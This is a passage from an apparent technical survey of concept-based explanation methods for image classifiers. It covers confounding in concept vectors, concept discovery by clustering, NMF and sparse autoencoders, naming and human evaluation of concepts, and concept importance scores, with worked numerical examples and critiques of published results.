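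They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This is good advice for explaining how the network handles familiar inputs, but it does not remove entanglement. If grass and zebras appear together in the training data, they will also appear together in a similar probe dataset.

### Concepts that are harder than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they explain. They therefore doubt that a network recognises a bathtub before it recognises a bathroom, as the explanation "this is a bathroom because it has a bathtub" suggests. They trained linear models to detect concepts from the features of a general image network and compared these models' precision with that of the scene classifier, adjusting for how common each concept or class was. In one explanation of "bathroom", all five concepts ("toilet", "shower",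 "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door") were harder to learn than "bathroom".

They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, and call learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation. That is too strict, because a network that detects only half of all bathtubs can still use the ones it detects as evidence for "bathroom". The comparison also favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while the concepts had only a linear model on top of features learned for another task. Low learnability is better treated as a warning that the concept's vector may be unreliable.

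### Confounding and the causal concept effect

The most basic problem is that a concept may only be correlated with what the network responds to. Suppose a classifier ignores stripes and gives a picture a zebra score of 0.9 if it contains grass and 0.1 if it does not. Grass appears in 80% of the striped pictures and 20% of the plain ones. The average score is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for striped pictures and 0.26 for plain ones, so stripes seem to add 0.48.

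This error carries over to a concept vector. If one unit records stripes, another records grass, and the group means are (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.2), the concept vector is their difference, (1, 0.6). A step along this vector adds grass as well as stripes, so it raises the zebra score and every photo counts as a "yes".

Goyal and colleagues (2019) proposed the causal concept effect as a measure that avoids this confusion. It is defined as

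E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

where f(x) is the classifier's output and "do" means that someone sets the concept C to present or absent while leaving unrelated properties alone. In the example, painting stripes onto a picture or removing them doesn't affect the grass, so the causal concept effect is zero.

Changing only the concept is easy in synthetic pictures, where the researcher controls every property, but harder in ordinary photos. For these, Goyal and colleagues use a generative model to produce versions with and without the concept, so the estimate depends on the quality of the edits. If the generative model also alters the grass when it removes the stripes, the estimate is confounded again.

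An easier partial remedy is to balance the examples. If all the striped and plain pictures contain grass, the difference of means in the example becomes (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), and the sensitivity is correctly zero. Schnoor and colleagues did something similar with their bird photos. Features such as wing colour are more common in some species than in others, so they compared birds with and without a feature within each species and averaged the differences. The scores could differ considerably from those based on all the photos together. For some of the smooth methods, the error relative to the balanced scores rose slightly with more pictures, because less random noise was left to mask the bias. Balancing works only for confounders that someone has thought of and labelled.

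People can also alter examples deliberately to mislead. Brown and Kvinge have shown that altering the probe examples can change the result of a concept test without changing the network. An auditor who tests a developer's network with the developer's own probe dataset should therefore at least repeat the test with independently collected pictures.

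## How are concepts found without naming them first?

TCAV tests only the concepts that a user thinks to name. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) had an algorithm search for concepts in basketball photos. The most important concept for the network was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They checked 50 of the training photos and found a jersey in 48. A user who had tested only "ball", "hoop" and "court" would not have learned that the jerseys mattered most.

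Discovery methods look for recurring patterns in the network's activations on many images. The user still chooses which images and which layer to search, and usually how many concepts to look for.

### One problem, different constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the main discovery methods all solve versions of one problem, called dictionary learning. They approximate each activation a by a weighted sum:

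a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_k v_k

The v's are concept vectors, which are the same for all images and together form the dictionary. The u's are coefficients that give the amount of each concept in each image. A method fits both to minimize the total squared error over all images.

Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0, 1) for "stripes" and (0, 1, 1) for "grass". A photo with the activation (2, 1, 3) then breaks down exactly:

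(2, 1, 3) = 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1)

The photo's activation is made up of two units of stripes and one of grass. TCAV computes each concept's vector separately, but here the vectors have to combine to account for the activation.

Many dictionaries can fit the same activations, so each method narrows the choice with a constraint:

- K-means clustering allows each activation only one concept, with a coefficient of 1. From the dictionary above it would pick (1, 0, 1), the nearer of the two vectors, and the grass would drop out of the description.
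- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular. The vectors for stripes and grass are not, so PCA could never return this dictionary.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in the vectors or the coefficients. The dictionary above qualifies.
- A sparse autoencoder uses a small network to compute the coefficients, and keeps most of them at zero.

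Fel and colleagues compared the first three on the last hidden layer of three image networks. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Coefficients equal to zero | Instability between subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

PCA reproduces the activations best, but its vectors change the most when the data change. Its vectors are also directions along which the images differ, so they may not capture a dog's head if every dog photo shows one. K-means vectors change the least, but the method cannot represent a photo as a mixture of concepts. Fel and colleagues favour NMF as a compromise between the two.

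The same template covers concept bottleneck models, according to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025). Their concept vectors come from labels instead of a search, but their coefficients are again non-negative. The activations that a dictionary can produce with non-negative coefficients form a cone. The cone of the two vectors above contains (2, 1, 3) but not (1, −1, 0), which would need a negative coefficient for grass.

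### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani and colleagues call their algorithm ACE, short for Automated Concept-based Explanation. It works on one class at a time:

1. Take about 50 photos of the class and cut each into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Do this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 patches, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. Enlarge every patch to the network's input size and record its activation at a late layer.
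3. Group the patches by k-means, so that patches with similar activations end up together.
4. Throw out the patches that lie far from the centre of their group.

The fourth step discards things that appear in the photos only by chance. Asphalt appears in nearly every photo of a police van, so it forms a solid group, but grass that appears in a single photo does not. ACE then ranks the groups by their TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception V3 for 100 ImageNet classes. For "police van", the lettering on the side mattered but the asphalt did not. For "carousel", the lights mattered more than the seats.

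ACE assumes that patches with similar activations also look similar to people, and that the network treats an enlarged patch much as it treats a whole photo. The second assumption is less likely to hold, because a stretched patch of zebra flank is unlike most training photos. LIME has the same problem with its blurred-out patches.

*Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) also objects that ACE cuts up the photo without regard to the network's own representations, and so explains image regions rather than internal concepts. This is slightly overstated, since the clustering step does use the network's activations. But ACE cannot find a property that never fills a patch of its own, such as a sepia tone or the distance between two eyes.

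Boubekki and Clemmensen instead cluster the activations themselves. Their method takes the activation at each position in the image, from one or more layers, and assigns it to the nearest of a few cluster centres. This divides the image into regions that the network represents in similar ways. To see how much information the clusters preserve, they predicted each image's class from its clusters alone. On a collection of photos of 200 bird species, the original network was right 79.1% of the time. Clusters from its last block of layers achieved 75.2%, but clusters from the last three blocks, which give more detailed maps, achieved only 52.8%. In the abstract, they describe a "slight reduction" in performance, which is fair for handwritten digits, where accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.5%, but not for the bird photos.

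### Building an image from parts

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) can describe one activation with several concepts. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) applies it to every position in the last feature maps of a convolutional network. In ResNet50, each photo has 49 such positions with 2,048 numbers each. The paper's method, ICE, replaces the 2,048 numbers at each position with a few dozen coefficients at most.

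"Invertible" means that multiplying the coefficients by the concept vectors approximately reconstructs the activation. A researcher can then run the rest of the network on the reconstruction to see whether the prediction changes. ACE doesn't allow this check, because it discards some patches and records only which group the others belong to.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) uses no negative numbers, so its concepts can only add to each other. Principal component analysis (PCA) might represent a dog as a general animal shape minus something cat-like, whereas NMF can only represent it as a sum of things that are present, such as ears, fur and a muzzle. People tend to find such parts easier to interpret.

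The same restriction limits where NMF works. NMF suits activations that have passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, as they do in many convolutional networks. In many other layers, including those of most vision transformers, activations can be negative. NMF can't exactly reproduce a vector such as (2, −1, 3), because adding non-negative vectors with non-negative coefficients never produces a negative number. The closest match is (2, 0, 3), which loses whatever the −1 represented. A variant called semi-NMF avoids the problem by requiring only the coefficients to be non-negative.

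*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) runs NMF on random crops of photos, with each channel averaged over the crop. It chooses the photos by the network's answer rather than the correct label, so the analysis includes the network's mistakes. In one case, a ResNet50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts for this answer looked to the researchers like "dirt" and "ski pants", clothing people might wear to clear snow from a drive.

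As Zhang and colleagues describe it, ICE learns one set of vectors for all positions, so a single "grass" vector can serve the whole photo, and only the coefficients vary from place to place. This does not fit Fel and colleagues' criticism that ICE ties concepts to a location, so that grass at the top of a photo and grass at the bottom count as different concepts.

CRAFT's more important novelty is recursion. In late layers, the activations for a class move closer together, and several concepts that were distinct in earlier layers can merge into one. If a user can't make sense of a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it, returns to an earlier layer and applies NMF to their activations there. The resulting vectors are sub-concepts.

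Fel and colleagues tested the sub-concepts on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. In the first test, participants saw five crops and had to spot the one that came from a different concept of the same class. With sub-concepts, the experts' accuracy rose from 70% to 75% and the laypeople's from 61% to 67%, but only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.043). In the second test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and about three quarters thought it fit the sub-concept better. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a crop will usually look more like the members of a smaller, more uniform group.

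### Concepts with more than one dimension

All these methods represent each concept as a single direction, whereas multi-dimensional concept discovery, proposed by Vielhaben and colleagues, uses a subspace, such as a plane.

Treating a concept as a plane instead of a single direction could help with colour, for example. Suppose two units of a layer represent red as (1, 0), yellow as (0, 1), green as (−1, 0), blue as (0, −1) and grey as (0, 0). No single direction separates the colours from grey. Along the "red" direction, for instance, yellow, blue and grey are all at 0. But if the concept is the whole plane, the distance from the origin shows how colourful something is, and the angle shows its colour.

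The method assumes that a concept's variations lie in a shared flat subspace, which is a weaker assumption than that they lie along a single direction, but it makes the concept harder to test and name. A plane contains infinitely many directions, so "a small step towards the concept" is ambiguous, and different parts of the plane may look quite different to a person.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) consists of an encoder, which computes the coefficients z from an activation a, and a decoder, which uses them to rebuild the activation:

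z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the concept vectors. In the simplest version, training adjusts all the weights and offsets to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k)

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the activation. The second penalises large coefficients, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

In the stripes-and-grass example, an encoder could get the correct coefficients, 2 and 1, by copying the first two numbers of (2, 1, 3). It would then detect stripes with the direction (1, 0, 0), although the decoder's stripes vector is (1, 0, 1). Pahde and colleagues found the same difference between the best direction for detecting a concept and the direction in which the concept moves the activation, which corresponds to the decoder's vector.

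Training with this penalty also makes the coefficients systematically too small. With λ = 0.5, the correct coefficients give a loss of 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Lowering the first coefficient from 2 to 1.9 adds an error of 0.02 but reduces the penalty by 0.05, so the loss falls to 1.47. A TopK SAE has no penalty. It keeps the K largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a threshold.

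Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list. The list may be longer than the number of units in the layer, because networks can apparently store more concepts than they have units by using overlapping directions. The concept vectors can contain negative numbers, so SAEs also work on layers with negative activations, where non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) can't be used. Researchers can train SAEs in small batches like any other network, which makes it practical to use hundreds of millions of activations. SAEs have become a standard tool for studying both language and vision models.

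An SAE for images doesn't by itself show which concepts are general and which are specific. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, address this with a Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. It lists its 8,192 concepts in a fixed order and divides them into six groups. The loss adds up several reconstruction errors:

Σⱼ ‖a − â(first lⱼ concepts)‖²

The first group has only about 65 concepts and must rebuild the activation by itself, so it learns broad ones. The later groups add detail. Wittenmayer and colleagues trained this SAE on CLIP's activations for about two billion image patches. It used an average of 12 active concepts per patch and reproduced about 73% of the variation in the activations.

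They then connected the concepts into a hierarchy. Concept A becomes a parent of concept B if A is active in at least 75% of the patches where B is active, with more weight given to patches where B is stronger. For example, "turtle" could become a parent of both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell". The rule uses patches because whole photos would produce false relations. Cows usually appear in photos with fields, but a patch that shows a cow seldom shows much of the field.

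### Retraining gives a different dictionary

A dictionary can reconstruct activations exactly and still contain the wrong concepts. Suppose the data contain only two activations, (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3). The vectors for stripes, (1, 0, 1), and grass, (0, 1, 1), rebuild both exactly, with coefficients of 2 and 1 for the first activation and 1 and 2 for the second. But a dictionary containing the two activations also rebuilds both, with only one non-zero coefficient for each. A method that rewards sparsity would select this second dictionary, although its two "concepts" are mixtures of stripes and grass.

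Large SAEs have many solutions of similar quality, and which one they reach depends partly on the random numbers at the start of training. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured the effect by training each type of dictionary four times on the same data. They matched the vectors of two runs one to one, in the way that gave the highest average cosine similarity, and called this average the stability. A value of 1 means that both runs found the same vectors. The following results are for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and dictionaries of 2,000 concepts:

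| Method | Variation reproduced | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty | 84% | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 90% | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.927 |

The SAEs that reproduced the activations best were also the least stable. Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that a stability near 0.5 means half the concepts reappear in a second run and the other half are new. But stability is an average, so it could also be near 0.5 if every vector had shifted moderately. Either case is bad for an explanation. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a similarity of only 0.58 to its closest match in another, so an auditor who reported that concept could not expect a colleague to find it again.

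Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Averaging over all the activations would be too slow, so the method first condenses them into 32,000 cluster centres using k-means. The relaxed version in the table lets each vector depart slightly from such an average. It is as stable as the NMF variants and almost as accurate as the TopK SAE.

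Some of this stability may come from how training starts. In the published pseudocode, the initial concept vectors are the cluster centres, so two runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary. Stable vectors can also be wrong. In the example with two activations, every weighted average of (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3) mixes stripes and grass, so a strict archetypal SAE would miss both concepts in every run. It can recover a concept only if some activations contain that concept nearly by itself.

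Fel and colleagues therefore also tested whether the methods could find known concepts. They made twelve sets of collages, each picture combining four objects such as gems, and checked whether each type of object had its own entry in the dictionary. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE detected the objects with 94% accuracy and the TopK SAE with 81%. This gap is larger than it looks because each set had between 9 and 20 types of object, so if they were equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. However, the collages suit a method that relies on distinct examples, and ordinary photos are less tidy.

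On ordinary photos, the relaxed version found some concepts in DINOv2 that a user would be unlikely to think of testing. One responded to the shadows of dogs, another to barbers but not their customers, and a third to the edges of petals.

### Giving the concepts names

To interpret a concept, researchers usually start with the images or patches where its coefficient is highest. These examples show the concept only at its strongest. If the top five images all contain sunflowers, the concept could be "sunflower", but it could also respond more weakly to anything yellow.

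Network Dissection automates the naming by giving each unit the annotators' label that best overlaps the area where the unit is active. The overlap is a ratio:

overlap = area in both / area in either

If a unit is active on 30 pixels, the label "beak" covers 50, and 20 pixels are in both, their intersection over union is 20 / (30 + 50 − 20) = 0.33. The same calculation can help name a concept from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but the name can only be one that the annotators used.

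Wittenmayer and colleagues measured how well their concepts overlap with labelled parts of objects. When they picked the best concept separately for each part in each photo, the average overlap was 0.44. When the same concept had to serve for a part in all photos, it was 0.15. The sparse autoencoder may have divided what annotators call a "head" into several more specific concepts, or its concepts may follow boundaries that people don't use, but the scores do not show which.

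For models like CLIP, which place images and text in the same latent space, a quicker way is to compare a concept vector with the vectors for many words and choose the word with the highest cosine similarity. This works for broad concepts but can fail for specific ones in a Matryoshka SAE, because the later vectors contain only the detail that the earlier ones left out. The vector for "baked potato" by itself was closest to "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. When Wittenmayer and colleagues added the vector for its parent concept, "potatoes", they got the right name. They also had to assemble a much larger vocabulary than earlier work had used, because the search can only return words in the vocabulary.

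Language models that accept images can describe a concept without a fixed list of descriptions. Wittenmayer and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the top five images for a concept, along with the regions where it was active, and asked for a short summary. Because a summary can be fluent even when the images have little in common, they also told the model to mark a concept as inconsistent if the images had no dominant theme. For 1,000 pairs of related concepts, the model labeled both concepts consistent in 727 cases. It identified a clear parent and child in 376 of these, and its choice matched the SAE's hierarchy in 300. The reported accuracy of 79.8% is 300 out of 376, so it excludes the 624 pairs for which the model did not identify a clear parent and child.

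### Checking the concepts with people

The simplest human test is whether people think a concept's examples belong together. Ghorbani and colleagues asked about 30 people to find the odd one out among six images. Participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less on what to call the concepts. On average, 56% described a concept with its most common word or a synonym. For one set of patches, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", so people can all see a group as coherent and still disagree about what it represents.

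Wittenmayer and colleagues ran a much larger study online. In the first part, participants saw the top five images for each of 908 concepts, with the active regions marked, and rated how consistent the images were from 1 to 5. Five people were to rate each concept. The researchers mixed in 92 control questions with images drawn at random from different concepts, and excluded anyone who rated any of these above 3. The remaining 152 participants rated more than half of the concepts as mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of the ratings were at least "somewhat consistent".

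This is good evidence that people can recognise many of the concepts from their strongest examples. We can infer little from it about the images on which a concept is weakly active, because the participants did not see them. The low scores for the control questions aren't an independent comparison, because the researchers had used those questions to decide whose answers to keep.

In the second part, participants named the concepts themselves in one or two words. Their names were closer in meaning to the automatic names than to names drawn at random from the same SAE. The difference was highly significant, but with so many concepts, any method that was right more often than chance could pass this test.

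The participants rated only CFM's concepts, so the study can't show that people find them clearer than those of other methods. To compare the methods, Wittenmayer and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether the ten strongest concept names for a photo described something in it. CFM's names beat randomly chosen ones by 42.8 percentage points, compared with 26.2 and 20.4 points for two earlier SAE-based methods. The result depends on both the concepts and their names, and CFM had the larger vocabulary, so an earlier method might have done better with a longer list of words, even if its concepts stayed the same.

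## How much does each concept count in one prediction, and where is it in the input?

Dictionary learning can break a photo's activation down into two units of stripes and one of grass, but these coefficients don't show how much each concept contributed to the prediction or which pixels it came from. Fel and colleagues treat concept importance as a more general form of feature attribution, applying the same formulas to concept coefficients instead of pixels.

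### Concepts in place of pixels

Suppose the zebra logit is 3u₁ − u₂, where u₁ is the amount of stripes and u₂ the amount of grass. A photo with u = (2, 1) has a logit of 5. Three common ways of scoring the concepts agree:

- Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the amount of the concept, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 for stripes and −1 × 1 = −1 for grass.
- Removing the stripes lowers the logit from 5 to −1, a loss of 6. Removing the grass raises it to 6, so grass scores −1.
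- With a baseline of zero, stripes add 6 and grass adds −1 in either order, so these are also the Shapley values.

If the concept vector has length 1, the slope here is the concept sensitivity. This sensitivity can be positive even if the photo contains no stripes, whereas gradient times input gives an absent concept a score of zero.

The agreement ends when the logit is not a linear function of the coefficients. If the logit is u₁²u₂, the same photo has a logit of 4 and these scores:

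| Method | Stripes | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Removal | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Gradient times input assumes that the slope stays the same as a concept decreases to zero, but here the slope for stripes gets flatter. Removing either concept brings the logit to zero, so removal credits each one with the whole logit. Shapley values split this joint effect equally between them.

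At the last hidden layer of a network like ResNet50, all three methods give a concept the same score. The logit is w·a + b, so a concept with vector v and coefficient u contributes u × (w·v). At earlier layers the scores can differ, so the user has to choose a method. At any layer, the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct gets no score.

### Sharing out completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, start from a whole set of concepts and measure how much of the model's accuracy the set can recover. They compute how close each part of an input is to each concept vector and set low values to zero. They then train a small network to turn these concept scores back into an activation, and run the rest of the original model on the result. The completeness of the set is

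(accuracy from the concepts − chance accuracy) / (model's accuracy − chance accuracy)

If the model is right 90% of the time, guessing 10% and predictions from the concepts 74%, completeness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8. For SHAP scores, completeness instead means that the scores add up to the change in the output.

ConceptSHAP divides completeness among the concepts using Shapley values. Suppose completeness is 0.5 with concept 1 alone, 0.4 with concept 2 alone and 0.8 with both. Concept 1 contributes 0.5 if it is added first and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 0.45. Concept 2 contributes 0.4 or 0.3, so its score is 0.35.

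ConceptSHAP can find some concepts that TCAV misses because it tests them in combination. Suppose a model answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present in a random half of the inputs. Neither concept alone helps predict the answer, but together they determine it, so ConceptSHAP gives each a score of 0.5. A step towards one concept raises the output when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present. Each concept's TCAV score would therefore be about 0.5, the same as for an irrelevant concept.

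ConceptSHAP doesn't measure how strongly a concept affects the output. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One covered direct criticism ("worst", "awful") and scored 0.280, while another covered weaker negative words ("not", "too") and scored 0.306. When they added phrases typical of each concept to the end of every test review, the direct criticism lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, but the weaker phrases lowered it only to 0.364. They suggest that the weaker concept scores higher because it helps with mildly negative reviews that the other misses. The four published scores add up to 0.90, although by definition they should add up to the set's completeness of 0.97.

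The scores also describe a whole dataset or class rather than a single prediction. Completeness compares accuracies, so even when it is 1, the concepts may not reproduce the model's individual answers. For example, two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs.

### Varying the concepts at random

In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues measure importance by turning concepts down at random. They multiply each coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activation, run the rest of the network and repeat this many times. Concept *i* then gets a total Sobol index:

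Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Y is the output and Mᵢ is the concept's multiplier. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every other multiplier is fixed.

For the linear zebra logit, Y = 6M₁ − M₂. The two concepts contribute variance in the ratio 36 to 1, so stripes score 0.97 and grass 0.03. The index squares each effect, so it loses the sign and exaggerates differences in size. For the logit u₁²u₂, the indices are 0.76 and 0.43. They add up to more than 1 because variation that depends on both concepts counts towards each index.

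Fel and colleagues prefer this index to concept sensitivity because gradients are noisy, especially at layers far from the output. They tested both on more than 100,000 images by removing concepts from the activation in order of importance. The logit fell faster when they ordered the concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. The test suits the Sobol index, though, since both involve shrinking coefficients and rerunning the network, whereas a TCAV score doesn't measure the size of an effect.

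### Finding a concept in the image

To locate a concept, CRAFT applies an ordinary attribution method to the concept's coefficient instead of the logit. For a new photo, it keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best rebuild the activation. A method that covers parts of the photo only has to repeat this calculation for each altered copy. A gradient-based method such as Grad-CAM also needs the rate at which the coefficient changes with the activation. No simple formula gives the coefficient, so CRAFT derives this rate from the conditions that the best fit must satisfy, a technique called implicit differentiation.

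In the earlier dictionary, stripes were (1, 0, 1) and grass was (0, 1, 1). As long as both coefficients stay positive, the best fit for stripes is

u₁ = (2a₁ − a₂ + a₃) / 3

For the activation (2, 1, 3) this gives the expected 2. The stripes coefficient therefore changes by 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3 per unit increase in the first, second and third activations. Combining these rates with the gradients of the activations gives the effect of each pixel on "stripes".

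Such a map shows where the network detects a concept, so grass will be bright even if it has no effect on the logit. Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues used on the woodpecker photo, shows where a concept counted toward the prediction. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the logit among the units of the layer below and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. Each channel of a hidden layer receives a share, called its relevance, which measures its importance for this prediction. Concept relevance propagation keeps the relevance of one chosen channel, sets that of the others to zero and continues down to the pixels.

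Suppose LRP divides a logit of 5 among three channels as 3, 1.5 and 0.5. Propagating relevance back to the input from the first channel alone produces a map of how its 3 is distributed over the pixels. If the propagation rules preserve the total at every layer, the three channels' maps add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap. The method treats each channel as a concept, but a channel may respond to several unrelated things.

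A ResNet50 classified a photo of an astronaut as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap marks the regions that mattered to that prediction but doesn't explain the wrong label. CRAFT produces one map for "dirt" and another for "ski pants", each with example crops from other photos, so a reader can see which regions the network associated with each concept.

### A network whose contributions add up

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object that CRAFT's concepts are not part of the network's own computation, so CRAFT can only estimate their importance. They place a sparse autoencoder inside an image network and pass only its reconstruction to the later layers, so the logit depends entirely on the concepts.

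The other layers are B-cos layers, which have no added constants. Each unit computes

output = (w·x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where x is the input, w is a weight vector of length 1 and B is a fixed number. For any one input, the cosine is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The same is true of a stack of such layers. Each logit is therefore exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of contributions from pixels. For a photo of a school bus, an early-layer concept for yellow accounted for 4.3% of the logit.

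Even when contributions sum exactly to the output, removing a concept can change the output by a different amount than its contribution, because the weights depend on the input. For example, a single unit with B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4) has w·x = 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 1.8. The first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0, but setting the second input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3.

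Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested the contributions by deleting concepts, using eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. Logits and accuracy fell faster when they deleted concepts in order of contribution than in order of gradient-based scores or Sobol indices. At early layers, much of the fall came from a few concepts that were active in every image. When the researchers left these concepts in place, the steep fall disappeared, but the contributions still gave the best order. The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because limited computation allowed only 4 sampling designs, whereas CRAFT uses 32. With thousands of concepts, even 4 designs took more than 32,000 runs per image.

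Accuracy on ImageNet dropped by less than 3% compared with the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder. But FaCT explains only networks built this way, so it can't explain an ordinary network already in use. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also acknowledge that a concept can have an exact contribution and still make no sense to a person.

### Saliency maps from concept vectors

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine concept vectors with LRP to explain existing convolutional networks. ConEx works as follows:

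1. A language model suggests visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow legs" for a heron, and a segmentation model looks for them in the photos. ConEx discards attributes that it finds too rarely or that cover too little of the object.
2. For each remaining concept, ConEx computes the difference of means between image segments that show it and segments that show other concepts.
3. It averages the resulting vector over positions, which leaves one weight per channel, and uses these weights to combine a photo's feature maps into a map of the concept.
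4. It multiplies this map by the LRP relevance of the channels associated with the concept, so that only regions where the concept is present and relevant stay bright.
5. It blacks out the concept's region and measures the relative drop in the class probability. If "zebra" falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the concept's weight is 0.25. The final heatmap is the weighted sum of the concept maps.

Elisha and colleagues compared the heatmaps with those of eight attribution methods. In the insertion test, they reveal pixels from most to least important and record how quickly the class probability rises. In the deletion test, they remove pixels in the same order and record how quickly it falls. These are some of the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet:

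| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.11 | 8.49 |
| Integrated iterated attributions | 58.03 | 9.53 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.81 | 12.74 |
| SHAP | 47.03 | 15.48 |

ConEx also came first with two other convolutional networks and on two collections of bird and dog photos, but its lead over the runner-up was usually about one point. Part of that lead may come from step 5, which weights concepts by an operation much like the deletion test.

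The birds in FunnyBirds are computer-generated, so researchers can remove a beak or a tail cleanly and see how the logit changes. ConEx scored 0.64 and integrated iterated attributions 0.59 on how well the importance they gave each part matched the change in the logit when that part was removed. A score of 0.5 means no correlation, so these scores correspond to average rank correlations of only 0.28 and 0.18. ConEx received the five body parts as its concepts, while the other methods had to score pixels without knowing which parts the test would remove.

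A more basic problem is that ConEx looks for attributes of the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a network that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photo, and no attribute suggested for ConEx is likely to match such a tag. Elisha and colleagues count it as a strength that ConEx excludes spurious correlations, but an auditor needs to see any that the network uses. ConEx also can't yet produce heatmaps for vision transformers, whose layers mix information from all parts of the image.

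### Baselines, altered inputs and shared meaning

Concept scores still depend on a baseline. For the logit 3u₁ − u₂ and u = (2, 1), a baseline of zero gives scores of 6 and −1. If the baseline is an average photo with one unit of each concept, the scores are 3 and 0. Zero is easier to justify as a baseline for a concept than for a pixel, because a coefficient of zero means the method found none of the concept, whereas a pixel value of zero means black. FaCT uses a zero baseline by design, since its layers add no constants.

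Scores based on removing a concept also depend on unusual inputs. Taking the stripes out of a zebra photo's activation may leave one that no real photo would produce, and ConEx's blacked-out regions are as artificial as LIME's patches. Boubekki and Clemmensen point out that CONE-SHAP, which replaces TCAV with SHAP in ACE, still has this problem because the network has to process cut-out pieces of photos.

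Concept scores are easier to summarise than heatmaps because a concept such as "stripes" refers to the same vector in every photo, so a user can average its scores across photos. Whether a user can also compare concepts across classes depends on the dictionary. CRAFT learns a separate dictionary for each class. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used it to study a basketball photo that a network had classified as "volleyball", a concept resembling "floor" appeared once for each class, and nothing linked the two. FaCT uses one dictionary for all classes. Its explanation of the same error showed that "ball", "jerseys" and "limbs" had contributed to the logits for both sports, which helps explain why the network confused them.

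## Do concept explanations match what the network computes?

To test whether an explanation is faithful, a researcher needs a surrogate, which predicts the network's output from the explanation alone, and a distance between that prediction and the real output. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define the faithfulness error as

average over inputs x of d(f(x), s(E(x)))

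where f(x) is the network's output, E(x) the explanation, s the surrogate and d the distance.

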